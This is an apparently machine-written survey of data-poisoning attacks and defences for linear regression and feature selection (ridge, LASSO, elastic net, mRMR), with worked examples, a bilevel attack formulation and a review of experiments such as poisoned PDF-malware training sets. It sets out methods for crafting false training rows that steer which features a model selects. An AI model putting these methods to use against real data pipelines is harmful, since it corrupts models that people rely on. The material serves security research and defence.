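# Defences against data poisoning in regression and feature selection

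## Regression, feature selection and the attacker who edits training data

Data poisoning is the deliberate insertion or alteration of training data to change what a model learns. The attacker needs no access to the finished model, because ordinary fitting carries the effects of the false data into its predictions. Linear regression is a good place to study the problem because its mathematics is simple enough to show exactly how a false entry changes the result, and because people rely on it. Carnerero-Cano, Muñoz-González and colleagues (2026), in *Stealthy Poisoning Attacks Bypass Defenses in Regression Settings*, list aircraft-engine monitoring, drug development and hedge-fund management among its uses. They add that the training data often come from scattered suppliers or from networked sensors that are easy to compromise.

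A regression predicts a numerical outcome, the response, from a set of input variables, the features. The training data form a table. Each row is one training example, with its feature values and its response. Each feature fills one column of a matrix $X$, the responses fill a vector $y$, and a cell is one single entry of the table. With $n$ rows and $p$ features, the linear model supposes that

$$y_i = x_i^\top \beta^* + e_i ,$$

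where $x_i$ holds the feature values of row $i$, $\beta^*$ holds the true coefficients (one per feature) and $e_i$ is noise. The analyst sees $X$ and $y$ and has to estimate $\beta^*$.

### Least squares and its penalties

A residual is the gap between a row's actual response and the response that the model predicts for it. Ordinary least squares chooses the coefficients that make the average squared residual as small as possible. It runs into trouble when features outnumber rows, since many different coefficient vectors then fit the data equally well. Such tables are common in biology: Alfons, Croux and Gelper (2013), in *Sparse least trimmed squares regression for analyzing high-dimensional large data sets*, work with cancer-cell data that have 59 rows and 22,283 features. The usual remedy is to add a penalty on large coefficients:

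$$\hat\beta = \arg\min_\beta \; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n \left(y_i - x_i^\top\beta\right)^2 + \lambda\,\Omega(\beta).$$

The number $\lambda \ge 0$ sets the strength of the penalty, and the choice of $\Omega$ distinguishes the four methods that Jagielski, Oprea and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating Machine Learning*, attack and defend:

- least squares: $\Omega(\beta) = 0$
- ridge regression: $\Omega(\beta) = \tfrac12\sum_j \beta_j^2$
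- LASSO (least absolute shrinkage and selection operator): $\Omega(\beta) = \sum_j \lvert\beta_j\rvert$
- the elastic net: $\Omega(\beta) = \rho\sum_j \lvert\beta_j\rvert + (1-\rho)\,\tfrac12\sum_j \beta_j^2$, with $\rho$ between 0 and 1

Papers differ over whether to average or halve the squared residuals, so a value of $\lambda$ from one paper must be converted before it is used in another.

Ridge penalises the squares of the coefficients and LASSO their absolute values, and only the LASSO penalty selects features by setting some coefficients to exactly zero. Zou and Hastie (2005), in *Regularization and variable selection via the elastic net*, give the solutions for uncorrelated features, each scaled so that its squares sum to one, when the penalty is added to the unscaled sum of squared residuals. If least squares would give a feature the coefficient $b$, ridge with penalty weight $\lambda_2$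 gives $b/(1+\lambda_2)$. LASSO with weight $\lambda_1$ moves $b$ towards zero by $\lambda_1/2$ and stops at zero. Take $\lambda_2 = 1$, $\lambda_1 = 2$ and two features with least-squares coefficients 3 and 0.4. Ridge returns 1.5 and 0.2 and keeps both features, while LASSO returns 2 and 0 and drops the second. With the same $\lambda_1$, LASSO drops a feature with $b = 0.98$ and keeps one with $b = 1.02$, so an attacker can flip the selection of a feature near the threshold by changing the data slightly.

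Ideally, the analyst would penalise the number of nonzero coefficients directly. Xiao, Biggio and colleagues (2015) note in *Is Feature Selection Secure against Training Data Poisoning?* that this makes the problem NP-hard, so no efficient general algorithm is known, and that the LASSO penalty is the tightest convex substitute. Ridge can also select features if the analyst ranks them by the absolute size of their coefficients and keeps the top few.

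Zou and Hastie name two standards for a model, accurate prediction on future data and ease of interpretation, and least squares often does badly on both. Feature selection drops irrelevant features, which reduces the variance of the estimates, shortens training and leaves a model that a person can read. The features whose true coefficients are not zero form the support, and their number $k$ is the sparsity. In some work, the list of features is itself the goal. Deng, Garg and colleagues (2020), in *A Separation Result Between Data-oblivious and Data-aware Poisoning Attacks*, imagine researchers looking for what makes a disease more severe, and a drug company that wants to advertise a medicine and poisons their data so that an irrelevant feature appears to contribute.

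### One false row among five

Five points are enough to show the basic weakness. Let the rows $(x, y)$ be (-2,-2), (-1,-1), (0,0), (1,1) and (2,2). The least-squares line through the origin has slope $\sum x_i y_i / \sum x_i^2 = 10/10 = 1$ and fits the points perfectly.

If an attacker changes the last response from 2 to -2, the slope becomes $2/10 = 0.2$. If the attacker instead replaces the whole row with (20,-20), the slope becomes $-394/406$, or about -0.97, so the fitted line falls even though four of the five points rise.

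| Last row | Slope | Residual of the last row | Largest residual among the other four (absolute) |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 2) | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| (2, -2) | 0.2 | -2.4 | 1.6 |
| (2, -7.85) | -0.97 | -5.91 | 3.94 |
| (20, -20) | -0.97 | -0.59 | 3.94 |

The attacks in the last two lines of the table both bring the slope down to -0.97. An attacker who can change only the response must set it to -7.85, and the false row then fits worse than any honest one. The false row (20,-20) fits better than three of the four honest rows, so an analyst who deleted the worst-fitting row would delete the honest row (-2,-2).

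Li, Lai and Cui (2020), in *Optimal Feature Manipulation Attacks Against Linear Regression*, derive the exact effect of adding one row $(x_0, y_0)$ to a least-squares fit with coefficients $\hat\beta$:

$$\hat\beta_{\text{new}} = \hat\beta + \frac{A x_0\,(y_0 - x_0^\top\hat\beta)}{1 + x_0^\top A x_0}, \qquad A = (X^\top X)^{-1}.$$

The factor in brackets is the new row's residual under the old fit. The term $x_0^\top A x_0$ measures the row's leverage, which is the pull it has on the fit because of its feature values, and it grows as those values become more unusual. For the four honest rows, the slope is 1 and $A = 1/6$. Adding (2,-2) shifts the slope by $2\times(-4)/(6+4) = -0.8$, and adding (20,-20) shifts it by $20\times(-40)/(6+400)$, or about -1.97. These shifts give the two slopes found above. The formula also explains why the final residual is small, since the fitted line must pass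 closer to the false point as $x_0$ grows.

This is why joint corruption, in which the attacker may change both the response and the features of a row, is treated as a separate problem. A defence that looks for badly predicted responses can miss rows whose features the attacker has also changed.

### What the attacker may change

Attackers differ first in whether they add rows or alter existing ones. Anyone who can submit data to a shared pool can add rows, but altering them takes more access. It also does more harm per row, since each replacement removes an honest example. *High Dimensional Robust Sparse Regression* (2018), a theoretical paper on fitting sparse models to corrupted data, assumes a strong attacker who can pick any fixed fraction of the rows and replace them with arbitrary values.

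Carnerero-Cano and colleagues divide attacks by whether the attacker controls only the response in a row, only the features, or both. This depends on how the data are produced. For example, an attacker who owns a sensor may control its readings while someone else records the outcome.

Defences also differ in what they assume limits the attacker. Much of robust statistics assumes that up to some number of rows may be false, by any amount, and that the rest are clean. *Robust High Dimensional Sparse Regression and Matching Pursuit* (Chen, Caramanis and Mannor, 2013) studies this model and a harsher one, in which the attacker may corrupt a limited number of cells in each column, in any rows. With 1,000 rows and 1,000 features, one false cell per column can be enough to corrupt every row. *On the Adversarial Robustness of LASSO Based Feature Selection* (Li, Lai and Cui, 2020) instead limits the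 total size of the changes. The attacker may change every response and every feature value, provided that $\lVert y - y_0\rVert \le \eta_y$ and $\lVert X - X_0\rVert \le \eta_x$, where $y_0$ and $X_0$ are the honest data and $\eta_y$ and $\eta_x$ are fixed bounds. A defence suited to one of these limits may be useless under another. For example, discarding suspicious rows requires that some rows are clean.

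Attack papers that limit the number of rows an attacker can corrupt usually bound the values in those rows too. Jagielski and colleagues confine every entry to the range of the training data. Deng and colleagues cap the size of each false row, reasoning that a single uncapped row can have an unlimited effect. A defender can impose such a cap by clipping extreme values.

### What the attacker knows

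Jagielski and colleagues distinguish a white-box attacker, who knows the training data and the learning algorithm, from a black-box attacker, who knows the algorithm and the features but has to collect substitute data. For feature selection, this distinction matters in at least some cases, even when the substitute data comes from the same source. Deng and colleagues prove that for any number of added rows, and any two probabilities $\varepsilon_1 < \varepsilon_2$, there is a regression problem in which an attacker who knows the exact distribution of the data but has not seen the sample changes LASSO's selection with probability at most $\varepsilon_1$, while an attacker who has seen the sample can do so with probability at least $\varepsilon_2$.

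The proof relies on chance correlation between irrelevant features and the noise. When there are a great many irrelevant features, this correlation will leave one or two so close to selection that a few false rows can get them selected. These features vary from sample to sample, so an attacker can search for them if the data is visible but otherwise has to guess.

Deng and colleagues ran a simulation with 300 rows and 500,000 features, varying only how much of the data the attacker saw before choosing a target feature. The attack always used false rows with a 1 in the target feature, a 1 in the response and zeros elsewhere. The attacker who saw nothing needed many more false rows on average. On two gene-expression datasets, even half of the data was not enough to identify the weakest feature. Partial knowledge helped sooner on MNIST, a less noisy collection of handwritten digits. The theorem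 shows only that such problems exist, so it does not guarantee that secrecy will protect a particular dataset. Most work on defences makes the safer assumption that the attacker sees everything.

### The attacker's problem in one formula

All these attackers face a problem of the same shape. Write $D$ for the honest data, $\Phi(D)$ for the set of datasets that the attacker is able to produce from it, $L$ for the learner's penalised loss and $W$ for whatever the attacker wants to increase. Then the attacker solves

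$$\max_{D' \in \Phi(D)} W\big(\hat\beta(D')\big) \quad\text{subject to}\quad \hat\beta(D') \in \arg\min_\beta L(D', \beta).$$

In the outer line, the attacker chooses the data, and in the inner line, the learner fits its model to that data as usual. $\Phi$ represents the choices described above, and $W$ represents the attacker's purpose. $W$ can be the prediction error on clean data if the attacker wants to do general damage, or the error on a few chosen cases if the attack is targeted. It can also be a function of the coefficients, which rewards the attacker for adding a feature to the model or removing one. *A Convex-Analytic Reformulation for Poisoning Attacks on Logistic Regression* (2026) uses the same two levels for logistic regression, a related model that predicts classes.

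What makes the problem hard is that the attacker influences $\hat\beta$ only through the fit. Two-level problems are NP-hard in general, and most attacks settle for following the gradient of $W$ uphill. The five-point example is small enough to solve outright. Suppose the attacker may replace the last row by any $(x,y)$ with both values between -20 and 20, and wants the largest squared error on new points from the line $y = x$. The inner problem has the solution

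$$s(x,y) = \frac{6 + xy}{6 + x^2},$$

and the outer problem is to make $(s-1)^2$ as large as possible. The best choice is $y = -20$ with $x$ about 2.77 (or the mirror image of that point), which gives a slope of -3.61. So (20,-20) was far from the most damaging row available. It was the better hidden one: the row at 2.77 has a residual of about 10, larger than any honest row's.

Carnerero-Cano and colleagues build this trade-off into the formula by adding a second objective, the risk of detection. They argue that a real attacker will care about detection because a defender who notices poisoning can discard the dataset, so the attacker will often prefer smaller changes to more rows.

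### Three kinds of success

A defence can succeed in three ways, and success in one does not guarantee the others. Low prediction error means the fitted model predicts the responses of new, clean rows well. Small coefficient error means the distance between the estimated and true coefficients, $\lVert\hat\beta - \beta^*\rVert_2$, is small. Support recovery means the model selects exactly the features in the support.

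Suppose feature A has variance 1, feature B equals A plus an independent disturbance of variance 0.0001, and the response equals A. The true coefficients are then (1, 0). A model that uses only B, with coefficients (0, 1), predicts very well because the two features are nearly identical. Its mean squared prediction error is 0.0001, one ten-thousandth of the variance of the response. But its coefficient error is $\sqrt2$, or about 1.41, which is worse than the error of 1 from setting both coefficients to zero. Its support is also wrong, because it includes B and omits A.

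LASSO is prone to this mistake. Zou and Hastie show that when two features are identical, LASSO has no unique solution and can divide the total coefficient between them in any proportion, including giving all of it to one. Ridge and the elastic net give them equal coefficients. When features are almost identical, small chance variations in the data determine which one LASSO selects, and an attacker can introduce such variations deliberately. Prediction on similar data hardly changes, so a defender who monitors only prediction error won't notice the attack. The harm comes later, when a doctor treats B believing that it causes the disease, or when B stops being correlated with A.

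Support recovery and bounded coefficient error do not imply each other. If the true coefficients are (5, 0), the estimate (5, 0.001) is almost perfect but has the wrong support. In this sense Chen and colleagues are right to describe support recovery as the more stringent demand. But the estimate (1, 0) has the right support and a coefficient error of 4. Accurate estimates can still be used to recover the support when the true nonzero coefficients are not too small. Take half the absolute value of the smallest true nonzero coefficient as a threshold. If every estimate is off by less than this threshold, then setting to zero all estimates below it in absolute value recovers the support exactly. The analyst has to know roughly what the threshold is.

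### Measuring how much corruption a method survives

The contamination fraction is the share of the training rows that the attacker controls. An attacker who adds 25 rows to 100 honest ones controls 25 out of 125, or 20%. Jagielski and colleagues observe that earlier work rarely considered more than 20%, on the assumption that attackers control only a small part of the data. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues doubt this, because many sensors come from the same few suppliers and share the same flaws, so compromising a large number takes little more effort than compromising one. They also object that most defences need the contamination fraction as an input, and defenders seldom know it.

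The breakdown point is the smallest fraction of corrupted rows that can make an estimate arbitrarily large. Alfons and colleagues define it, for a dataset $Z$ of $n$ rows, as

$$\varepsilon^*(\hat\beta; Z) = \min\left\{\frac{m}{n} : \sup_{\tilde Z}\,\lVert\hat\beta(\tilde Z)\rVert_2 = \infty\right\},$$

where $\tilde Z$ ranges over all datasets that result from replacing $m$ of the rows with arbitrary values. In the five-point example, changing the last response to -1,000,000 sends the slope to about -200,000, and a larger number would send it further. The breakdown point of least squares is therefore 1/5 there and $1/n$ in general, and Alfons and colleagues prove that LASSO's is also $1/n$.

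A high breakdown point rules out only unlimited damage. The row (20,-20), for example, reversed the sign of the slope without making it large. A rule that always set every coefficient to zero would never break down. The definition also does not depend on the support, so an estimate can stay bounded under heavy corruption while every feature it selects is wrong.

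## Poisoned PDF files and the features that LASSO picks

In 2015, Xiao and colleagues ran the first security test of feature selection under poisoning, using the task of telling malicious PDF files from harmless ones. PDFs are good carriers for malware because they can embed Flash, JavaScript and executable code. Keywords in the file show the type of each embedded object. The researchers counted these keywords, used LASSO, ridge and the elastic net to select the most useful ones, and then added false files to the training data.

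### 300 files and 114 keywords

They took 5,993 malicious files from Contagio, a malware collection, and 5,951 harmless files from the web. They compiled a list of 114 keywords from the 1,000 earliest files. Each feature is the number of times one keyword occurs in a file, capped at 20 and divided by 20 so that it lies between 0 and 1. From the remaining files they drew five training sets of 300 and five test sets of 5,000, and averaged the results over the five runs. The response is 1 for one class and -1 for the other. All three methods fit it by penalised least squares, and the sign of the prediction determines the predicted class.

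The attacker could add up to 75 files to the 300, making up to 20% of the combined set poisoned. An attacker with full knowledge used the actual training set to plan the attack, and one with partial knowledge used another 300 files from the same source. Both optimised only the keyword counts and left the label of each added file fixed, whereas some later attacks on regression optimise the response too. Fixed labels are realistic here because antivirus software often does the labelling, in which case an attacker controls a file's contents but not its label.

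### How the attacker improves a false file

The attacker wants to make the learner's own penalised loss as large as possible on clean files:

$$W = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^m \tfrac12\big(f(x_j)-y_j\big)^2 + \lambda\,\Omega(\beta), \qquad f(x) = x^\top\beta + b .$$

The sum runs over the $m$ clean files that the attacker holds, but the learner fits $\beta$ and $b$ to the clean and false files together. To find out how the fit responds to a change in a false file $x_c$, Xiao and colleagues use the fact that the gradient of the learner's loss is zero at the optimum and has to stay zero when $x_c$ moves slightly. Differentiating this condition gives, with the intercept left out,

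$$(\Sigma + \lambda v)\,\frac{\partial\beta}{\partial x_c} = -\frac1n\Big[x_c\beta^\top + \big(f(x_c)-y_c\big)I\Big].$$

Here $\Sigma$ is the average of $x_i x_i^\top$ over the training files and $I$ is the identity matrix. The term $v$ is zero for LASSO, $I$ for ridge and $(1-\rho)I$ for the elastic net. The attacker solves this system to find which keyword counts to change.

The attacker changes one false file along the gradient of $W$, moves any feature outside the range from 0 to 1 back into it, refits the model and goes on to the next file. The cycle repeats until $W$ stops rising. This is more flexible than adding files one at a time and leaving them fixed, because earlier files keep changing as later ones do. Since keyword counts are whole numbers, the attacker uses the gradient only as a guide, trying changes to the counts with the largest gradients one at a time and keeping the change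 that raises $W$ most.

A short calculation shows why a handful of files can be enough to change the selection. LASSO leaves feature $j$ out of the model as long as

$$\left|\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n x_{ij}\,\big(y_i - f(x_i)\big)\right| \le \lambda .$$

Suppose the attacker adds 15 files, just under 5% of the new total of 315. If each has the maximum value of 1 for keyword $j$ and a label of -1 where the model predicts 1, together they shift this average by $15\times 2/315$, or about 0.095, before the learner refits. That is more than nine times the $\lambda = 0.01$ that Xiao and colleagues use in a two-dimensional illustration of their attack. The attacker doesn't have to choose between keywords, since one file can contain the maximum count of all 114. Deng and colleagues limit false rows more strictly. The absolute values in a row may add up to at most 1, so an attacker who gives one feature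 a larger absolute value has less left for the others.

### Measuring how far the selection has moved

To see how far the selected features had changed, Xiao and colleagues used an index that Kuncheva (2007), in *A Stability Index for Feature Selection*, had designed for comparing repeated runs of a selection procedure on the same data. Take two sets of $k$ features each, out of $d$ in total, with $r$ features in common. Two sets drawn at random share $k^2/d$ features on average, and the index measures the overlap beyond that:

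$$I_C = \frac{r - k^2/d}{k - k^2/d} = \frac{rd-k^2}{k(d-k)} .$$

For the PDF data, $d = 114$. Suppose an analyst lists the top 30 keywords before and after an attack, and 15 appear on both lists. Half of the list has survived, but chance alone would preserve $900/114$, or about 8. The index is

$$\frac{15\times114 - 900}{30\times84} = \frac{810}{2520} \approx 0.32 .$$

The index would be 1 if all 30 keywords had remained and about 0 if only 8 had. The correction for chance matters more for longer lists, because two random lists of 50 keywords share about 22. After an exploratory experiment on ten datasets, Kuncheva suggested treating values of at least 0.5 as high stability, so 0.32 would count as low.

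Xiao and colleagues ranked the features by the absolute value of their coefficients. They then compared the top 30 features selected with and without poisoning, and did the same for the top 50.

### What the false files did

At 20% poisoning, LASSO's classification error rose from about 2% to about 20%, or from roughly 100 mistakes to 1,000 on a test set of 5,000 files. The elastic net and ridge did slightly better. Xiao and colleagues also tried copying random training files and reversing their labels, which did far less damage. The harm therefore depended heavily on the optimised keyword counts, not on wrong labels alone.

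Feature selection broke down much sooner. The index fell quickly towards zero, especially for LASSO and the elastic net. Xiao and colleagues report that less than 5% poisoning (at most 15 false files) made LASSO's choice of features almost random. Ridge kept more of its original ranking.

Their conclusion that the attacker can "almost arbitrarily control feature selection" is stronger than their measurements support. Their attacker was trying to raise the loss, and an index near zero means only that the poisoned list resembles the clean one no more than a random list would. The experiment did not test whether an attacker could get a particular keyword onto the list or keep one off it. The attack of Deng and colleagues, which pushes one chosen feature into LASSO's model, is better evidence of control.

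Partial knowledge made no substantial difference, whereas it matters in the problems that Deng and colleagues constructed, because there the attacker has to find a chance correlation in one particular sample. An attacker who wants to do general damage can exploit whatever the two samples have in common, and only 114 features produce few chance correlations for the attacker to miss.

The index is also a poor fit for LASSO. Nogueira, Sechidis and Brown (2018), in *On the Stability of Feature Selection Algorithms*, point out that it requires a fixed number of features, while selection by an absolute-value penalty returns a varying number. Taking the top 30 solves this only if LASSO gives at least 30 features a nonzero coefficient. If it keeps 20, the other ten places go to keywords tied at zero, whose arbitrary order alone lowers the index. Xiao and colleagues note that ridge selected larger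 sets of features than LASSO, so their measurement method could account for some of the gap between the two.

### Does sparsity help the attacker?

Xiao and colleagues suggest that ridge resists poisoning better because it spreads its weight more evenly over the features, so each training file has less influence on the selection. They also argue that sparse methods in general are easier targets. The expected squared error of a prediction consists of noise, variance and squared bias. Variance is how much the predictions scatter from one training sample to another, and bias is the gap between their average and the truth. A method that selects few features accepts more bias in return for less variance, which protects it well against random disturbances. But a poisoning attack pushes the data systematically in one direction, which adds to the bias.

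They did not measure bias or variance under attack, and list this as future work. The argument also does not clearly distinguish the two methods, because ridge also adds bias to reduce variance when it shrinks its coefficients.

The paper's formula for $\partial\beta/\partial x_c$ suggests a more specific reason why ridge is less affected than LASSO. Suppose a combination of features hardly varies in the training data, so that $\Sigma$ has the value 0.001 in that direction, and $\lambda = 0.01$. As long as the same features stay in the model, LASSO's coefficients respond to a poisoned file in proportion to $1/0.001 = 1000$. For ridge, the factor is $1/0.011$, or about 91. Such directions arise when two keywords nearly always occur together, which is also when LASSO may keep either one. On this account, ridge is less affected because its squared penalty damps the response, not because LASSO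 selects fewer features.

The elastic net could help decide between these explanations, since it has some of ridge's damping but still sets coefficients to zero. Its index fell much as LASSO's did, which supports sparsity as the cause, at least for selection. However, coefficients tied at zero would distort the elastic net's index in the same way as LASSO's.

Studies of a different attack, in which someone disguises a malicious file after training, have had mixed results. Xiao and colleagues cite one that found sparse models easier to evade. But *Data poisoning against information-theoretic feature selection* (Liu and Ditzler, 2021) describes another that found the absolute-value penalty to be the best defence when the attacker alters only a few features.

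Carnerero-Cano, Muñoz-González and colleagues (2023) make the most direct challenge in *Hyperparameter Learning under Data Poisoning*. They object that Xiao and colleagues chose $\lambda$ once and kept it fixed regardless of how many poisoned files the attacker added. In their experiments, the defender has a small set of trusted data and picks the $\lambda$ whose model predicts that data best, so the penalty can increase as the attacker adds more poisoned data. The attacker knows the trusted set and accounts for it when designing the attack. Ordinary cross-validation would not give the same protection, because every split would contain poisoned rows.

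They tested this with logistic regression on pairs of image classes, using 5,000 training rows, 500 or 1,000 trusted rows and up to 35% poisoning. When they kept the $\lambda$ that suited clean data, as Xiao and colleagues had done, error rose sharply. A very large fixed $\lambda$ limited the damage but made predictions worse when there was no attack. Choosing $\lambda$ on the trusted set kept the rise in error moderate without that drawback, and the absolute-value and squared penalties then did about equally well. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues call the earlier view "overly pessimistic".

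So sparsity need not make predictions easier to poison if the defender has some trusted data. It is less clear whether sparsity makes the selection of features easier to poison. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues also applied Kuncheva's index, in their case to selection with the squared penalty, and report that regularisation stabilises the selection.

Ridge's lead also depends on the strength of the attack. Xiao and colleagues used gradient steps, which can stop at a local maximum, so worse damage than they measured may be possible. *Generating Poisoning Attacks against Ridge Regression Models with Categorical Features* (2025) treats categories as binary variables and searches over them explicitly. On two public datasets, this produced stronger attacks on ridge than earlier methods had.

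### What the PDF test leaves open

Xiao and colleagues had fewer than three training files per feature. With so little data, LASSO's choices are likely to vary even between unpoisoned samples, and 15 false files have more influence than they would among 30,000. Xiao and colleagues suggest studying the ratio of training files to features. They report the harm by percentage of files poisoned, but their finding does not show that 5% would do the same harm in a much larger training set.

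The experiment also used a single dataset, with two classes as the response. Nobody knows which keywords truly matter in it, so the experiment could compare a poisoned selection with a clean one but not test support recovery or coefficient error. If LASSO swapped one keyword for another that nearly always appears with it, the index would fall even though the new list might be as good as the old one.

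The cap of 20 on keyword counts is itself a defence. Xiao and colleagues chose it because it limited the attacker without reducing accuracy on clean data. They report results only for this cap, so we don't know how much damage a lower cap would have prevented. The attack produces lists of keyword counts, which a real attacker would still have to turn into working PDFs.

### Selectors based on mutual information

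Many selectors do not fit a regression at all. They score each feature by its mutual information with the response, which is the amount by which knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other. For a feature $F$ and a response $Y$ that each take a limited number of values,

$$I(F;Y) = H(F) + H(Y) - H(F,Y), \qquad H(Z) = -\sum_z P(z)\log_2 P(z).$$

The entropy $H$ measures uncertainty in bits. If the response is 0 or 1 with equal probability, a feature that always equals the response has a mutual information of 1 bit with it, and an unrelated feature has 0. Unlike a linear coefficient, mutual information also captures nonlinear relationships.

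Selectors of this kind usually start with the feature that has the most mutual information with the response and then add others one at a time. A common rule, called mRMR (minimum redundancy, maximum relevance), picks the feature with the highest value of

$$I(F;Y) - \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{G\in S} I(F;G),$$

where $S$ is the set already selected. The second term penalises features that repeat what the selector already has. A wrong first choice therefore affects all the later ones.

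Liu and Ditzler attack the selector's first choice of feature. *Data Poisoning Attacks against MRMR* (2019), their earlier paper, targeted mRMR alone. The attacker picks a "fake best" feature and adds rows until that feature's mutual information with the response exceeds that of the true best. Suppose 100 rows are split evenly between two classes. Feature A matches the class in 90 rows and feature B in 80, with the mismatches spread evenly over the classes, so A has about 0.53 bits of mutual information with the class and B about 0.28. The attacker then adds 12 rows, six from each class, in which B matches the class and A does not. A now matches in 90 of 112 rows and B in 92. Their mutual information with the class becomes about 0.29 and 0.32 bits, so the selector picks B first.

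Real data has more combinations of values to choose from. Liu and Ditzler treat the number of false rows with each combination as an unknown, solve for the numbers that widen the gap most, and increase the total until the order flips. To make the false rows hard to spot, they allow only combinations in which the class already occurs with the value of at least one of the two features. They copy the values of all other features from randomly chosen real rows.

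They tested seven selectors on 16 datasets, keeping 15% of the features each time and averaging over 30 resampled trials. For each dataset they reported the error for the fake best feature that disturbed the selection most. The table gives some results for JMI (joint mutual information), which scores a feature by how much information it and each already selected feature together provide about the class. A decision tree then made predictions from the selected features.

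| Dataset | Honest training rows | False rows | Contamination fraction | Error before | Error after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| wine | 134 | 58 | 30% | 9.8% | 25.8% |
| splice | 2,382 | 1,873 | 44% | 5.1% | 16.9% |
| pengcolon | 47 | 40 | 46% | 17.1% | 25.8% |
| krvskp | 2,397 | 1,045 | 30% | 6.1% | 11.7% |
| landsat | 4,827 | 800 | 14% | 10.4% | 10.5% |
| spect | 201 | 17 | 8% | 22.3% | 23.9% |

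Across the 16 datasets, the rise in error was statistically significant for all seven selectors, though in a few individual cases error did not rise. The same false rows work against different selectors because all seven start with the same feature.

The attack needs a lot of poisoned data. Most of these contamination fractions are far above the 5% that disrupted LASSO on the PDF files, and the fraction needed grows as the fake best feature becomes less informative. Liu and Ditzler explain that their attack has to change the distribution of the data, while other attacks only push points across a decision boundary. Hiding the attack also takes more rows. On four datasets, far fewer were enough once they dropped the restriction on combinations. They say that the false files of Xiao and colleagues are easy to detect and that their own rows are indistinguishable from real ones, but they infer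 this from how they construct the rows. Even if each row looks real, a defender might notice the attack when the added rows nearly double the size of the training set.

In *Attack Transferability Against Information-Theoretic Feature Selection*, Gupta, Golota and Ditzler found that a gradient-based attack significantly reduced the stability of mRMR and two related information-theoretic selectors on five datasets. Switching from LASSO to a selector based on mutual information is therefore not a defence in itself.

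### Recent tests

Work from 2025 and 2026 addresses a question close to the one Xiao and colleagues asked, but does not repeat their test. *A Convex-Analytic Reformulation for Poisoning Attacks on Logistic Regression* uses a similar set-up, with 5% to 20% poisoning and every feature between 0 and 1, on data that include spam and breast-cancer records. It examines how much the attack damages classification and how much computation the attack requires.

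*Federated learning under attack* (2025) concerns models that several parties train together on computer-network data. The attacker uses a random forest, a collection of decision trees, to find the most influential features, then alters them at random. The defence trains on randomly chosen subsets of features, of sizes such as 50 and 400, and was highly effective against this attack. The attacker has no fixed selection to corrupt, but an analyst can't use a random subset to learn which features matter.

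In *Adversarial LassoNet*, Huang, Xu and colleagues (2026) try to make the selection itself more stable. They start from a neural network that selects features with a LASSO-like penalty. At each training step, they shift every input slightly in the direction that most increases the loss, and fit the network to both the original and the shifted inputs. On images of digits with misleading colours, this made the selected features 6.3% more reproducible, with nearly the same number selected. The shifts are small and don't change the class labels, and the experiments test changes between training and later data, so the results don't show how the method would cope with false training rows.

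## Small changes spread over every response and feature

In the PDF test, the attacker added false files and left the honest ones unchanged. Li and colleagues study an attacker who instead edits the whole table the analyst already has, within a limit on the total change. This attacker sees all the data and knows that the analyst will run LASSO.

The attack also has a more specific aim than raising the loss. The attacker picks a set $S$ of features to suppress and a set $E$ to promote, and wants the remaining features, $U$, to keep their coefficients. With $\beta_0$ for the coefficients that LASSO finds on the honest data and $\hat\beta$ for those it finds on the edited data, the attacker minimises

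$$\frac12\Big[\sum_{i\in S} s_i\hat\beta_i^2 \;-\; \sum_{i\in E} |e_i|\,\hat\beta_i^2 \;+\; \sum_{i\in U}\mu_i\big(\hat\beta_i-\beta_{0,i}\big)^2\Big].$$

The attacker chooses the positive weights $s_i$, $|e_i|$ and $\mu_i$, and a lower total is better for the attacker. The last sum is for concealment, since an analyst is less likely to suspect an attack if most of the model looks as expected.

The budgets $\eta_y$ for the responses and $\eta_x$ for the features limit the $p$-norm of the changes, so the size of the changes a budget allows depends on $p$. For example, if there are 30 responses and $\eta_y=5$, then with $p=1$ the absolute changes may add up to at most 5, or 0.17 per response on average, whereas with $p=\infty$ every response may change by up to 5.

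### Getting a gradient past the kink

To follow a gradient, the attacker needs to know how each coefficient responds to a small edit. This is harder with LASSO because the slope of the absolute value in its penalty jumps from -1 to 1 at zero.

In the earlier case of a single scaled feature with least-squares coefficient $b$ and a penalty weight of 2, LASSO moves $b$ towards zero by 1 and stops at zero. If $b=0.5$, a small edit to the data leaves the LASSO coefficient at zero, so the derivative is zero and an attacker who wants to promote the feature can't tell from it which way to change the data. At $b=1$ the derivative jumps from 0 to 1 and is undefined.

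Li and colleagues get round this in two steps. They first give each coefficient a ceiling $u_i$, require $-u_i\le\beta_i\le u_i$, and penalise the ceilings in place of the absolute values. This has the same solution as LASSO, because each ceiling sinks until it touches $|\beta_i|$. They then replace the hard limits with a logarithmic barrier:

$$\min_{\beta,u}\;\lVert y-X\beta\rVert_2^2+\lambda\sum_i u_i-\frac1t\sum_i\log\big(u_i^2-\beta_i^2\big).$$

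The barrier grows without limit as a coefficient approaches its ceiling, so the solution always stays strictly inside, where everything is smooth. As $t$ increases, the barrier matters less and the solution approaches LASSO's. The derivative now has a simple form:

$$\frac{\partial\hat\beta}{\partial y}=(X^\top X+D)^{-1}X^\top,\qquad D_{ii}=\frac{1}{t\,(u_i^2+\hat\beta_i^2)} .$$

Without $D$ this would be the derivative for ordinary least squares. If LASSO would drop a feature, its $u_i$ and $\hat\beta_i$ are both close to zero, so $D_{ii}$ is large and the coefficient barely changes. For a feature that LASSO keeps, $D_{ii}$ is small. In the one-feature example with $t=10$, the derivative is about 0.16 at $b=0.5$ and 0.53 at $b=1$, so the attacker has a direction to follow in both cases. With $t=1000$ the derivative at $b=0.5$ is only 0.002, so a very accurate approximation brings back the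 original difficulty.

A similar formula applies to edits to the features. The attacker then improves the attack step by step, as in the PDF attack, bringing the data back within the budget after each step. This method may also fail to find the strongest attack.

### What the edits achieved

For their synthetic test, Li and colleagues drew a table of 30 rows and 50 features from a standard normal distribution and gave ten of the features nonzero true coefficients. They chose one coefficient at random to promote and another to suppress, and compared three attackers under $p=1$ budgets.

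| Attacker changes | Budget | Attacker's objective | Promoted coefficient (absolute) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responses only | 5 | 0.0095 | no bound follows |
| Features only | 5 | -0.0969 | at least 0.44 |
| Both | 5 for each | -0.2291 | at least 0.68 |

The last column follows from the objective. Only the promotion term can be negative, and its weight here was 1, so an objective of -0.2291 requires a promoted coefficient of at least $\sqrt{2\times0.2291}\approx0.68$. The nonzero true coefficients came from a standard normal distribution, so a typical one was about this size.

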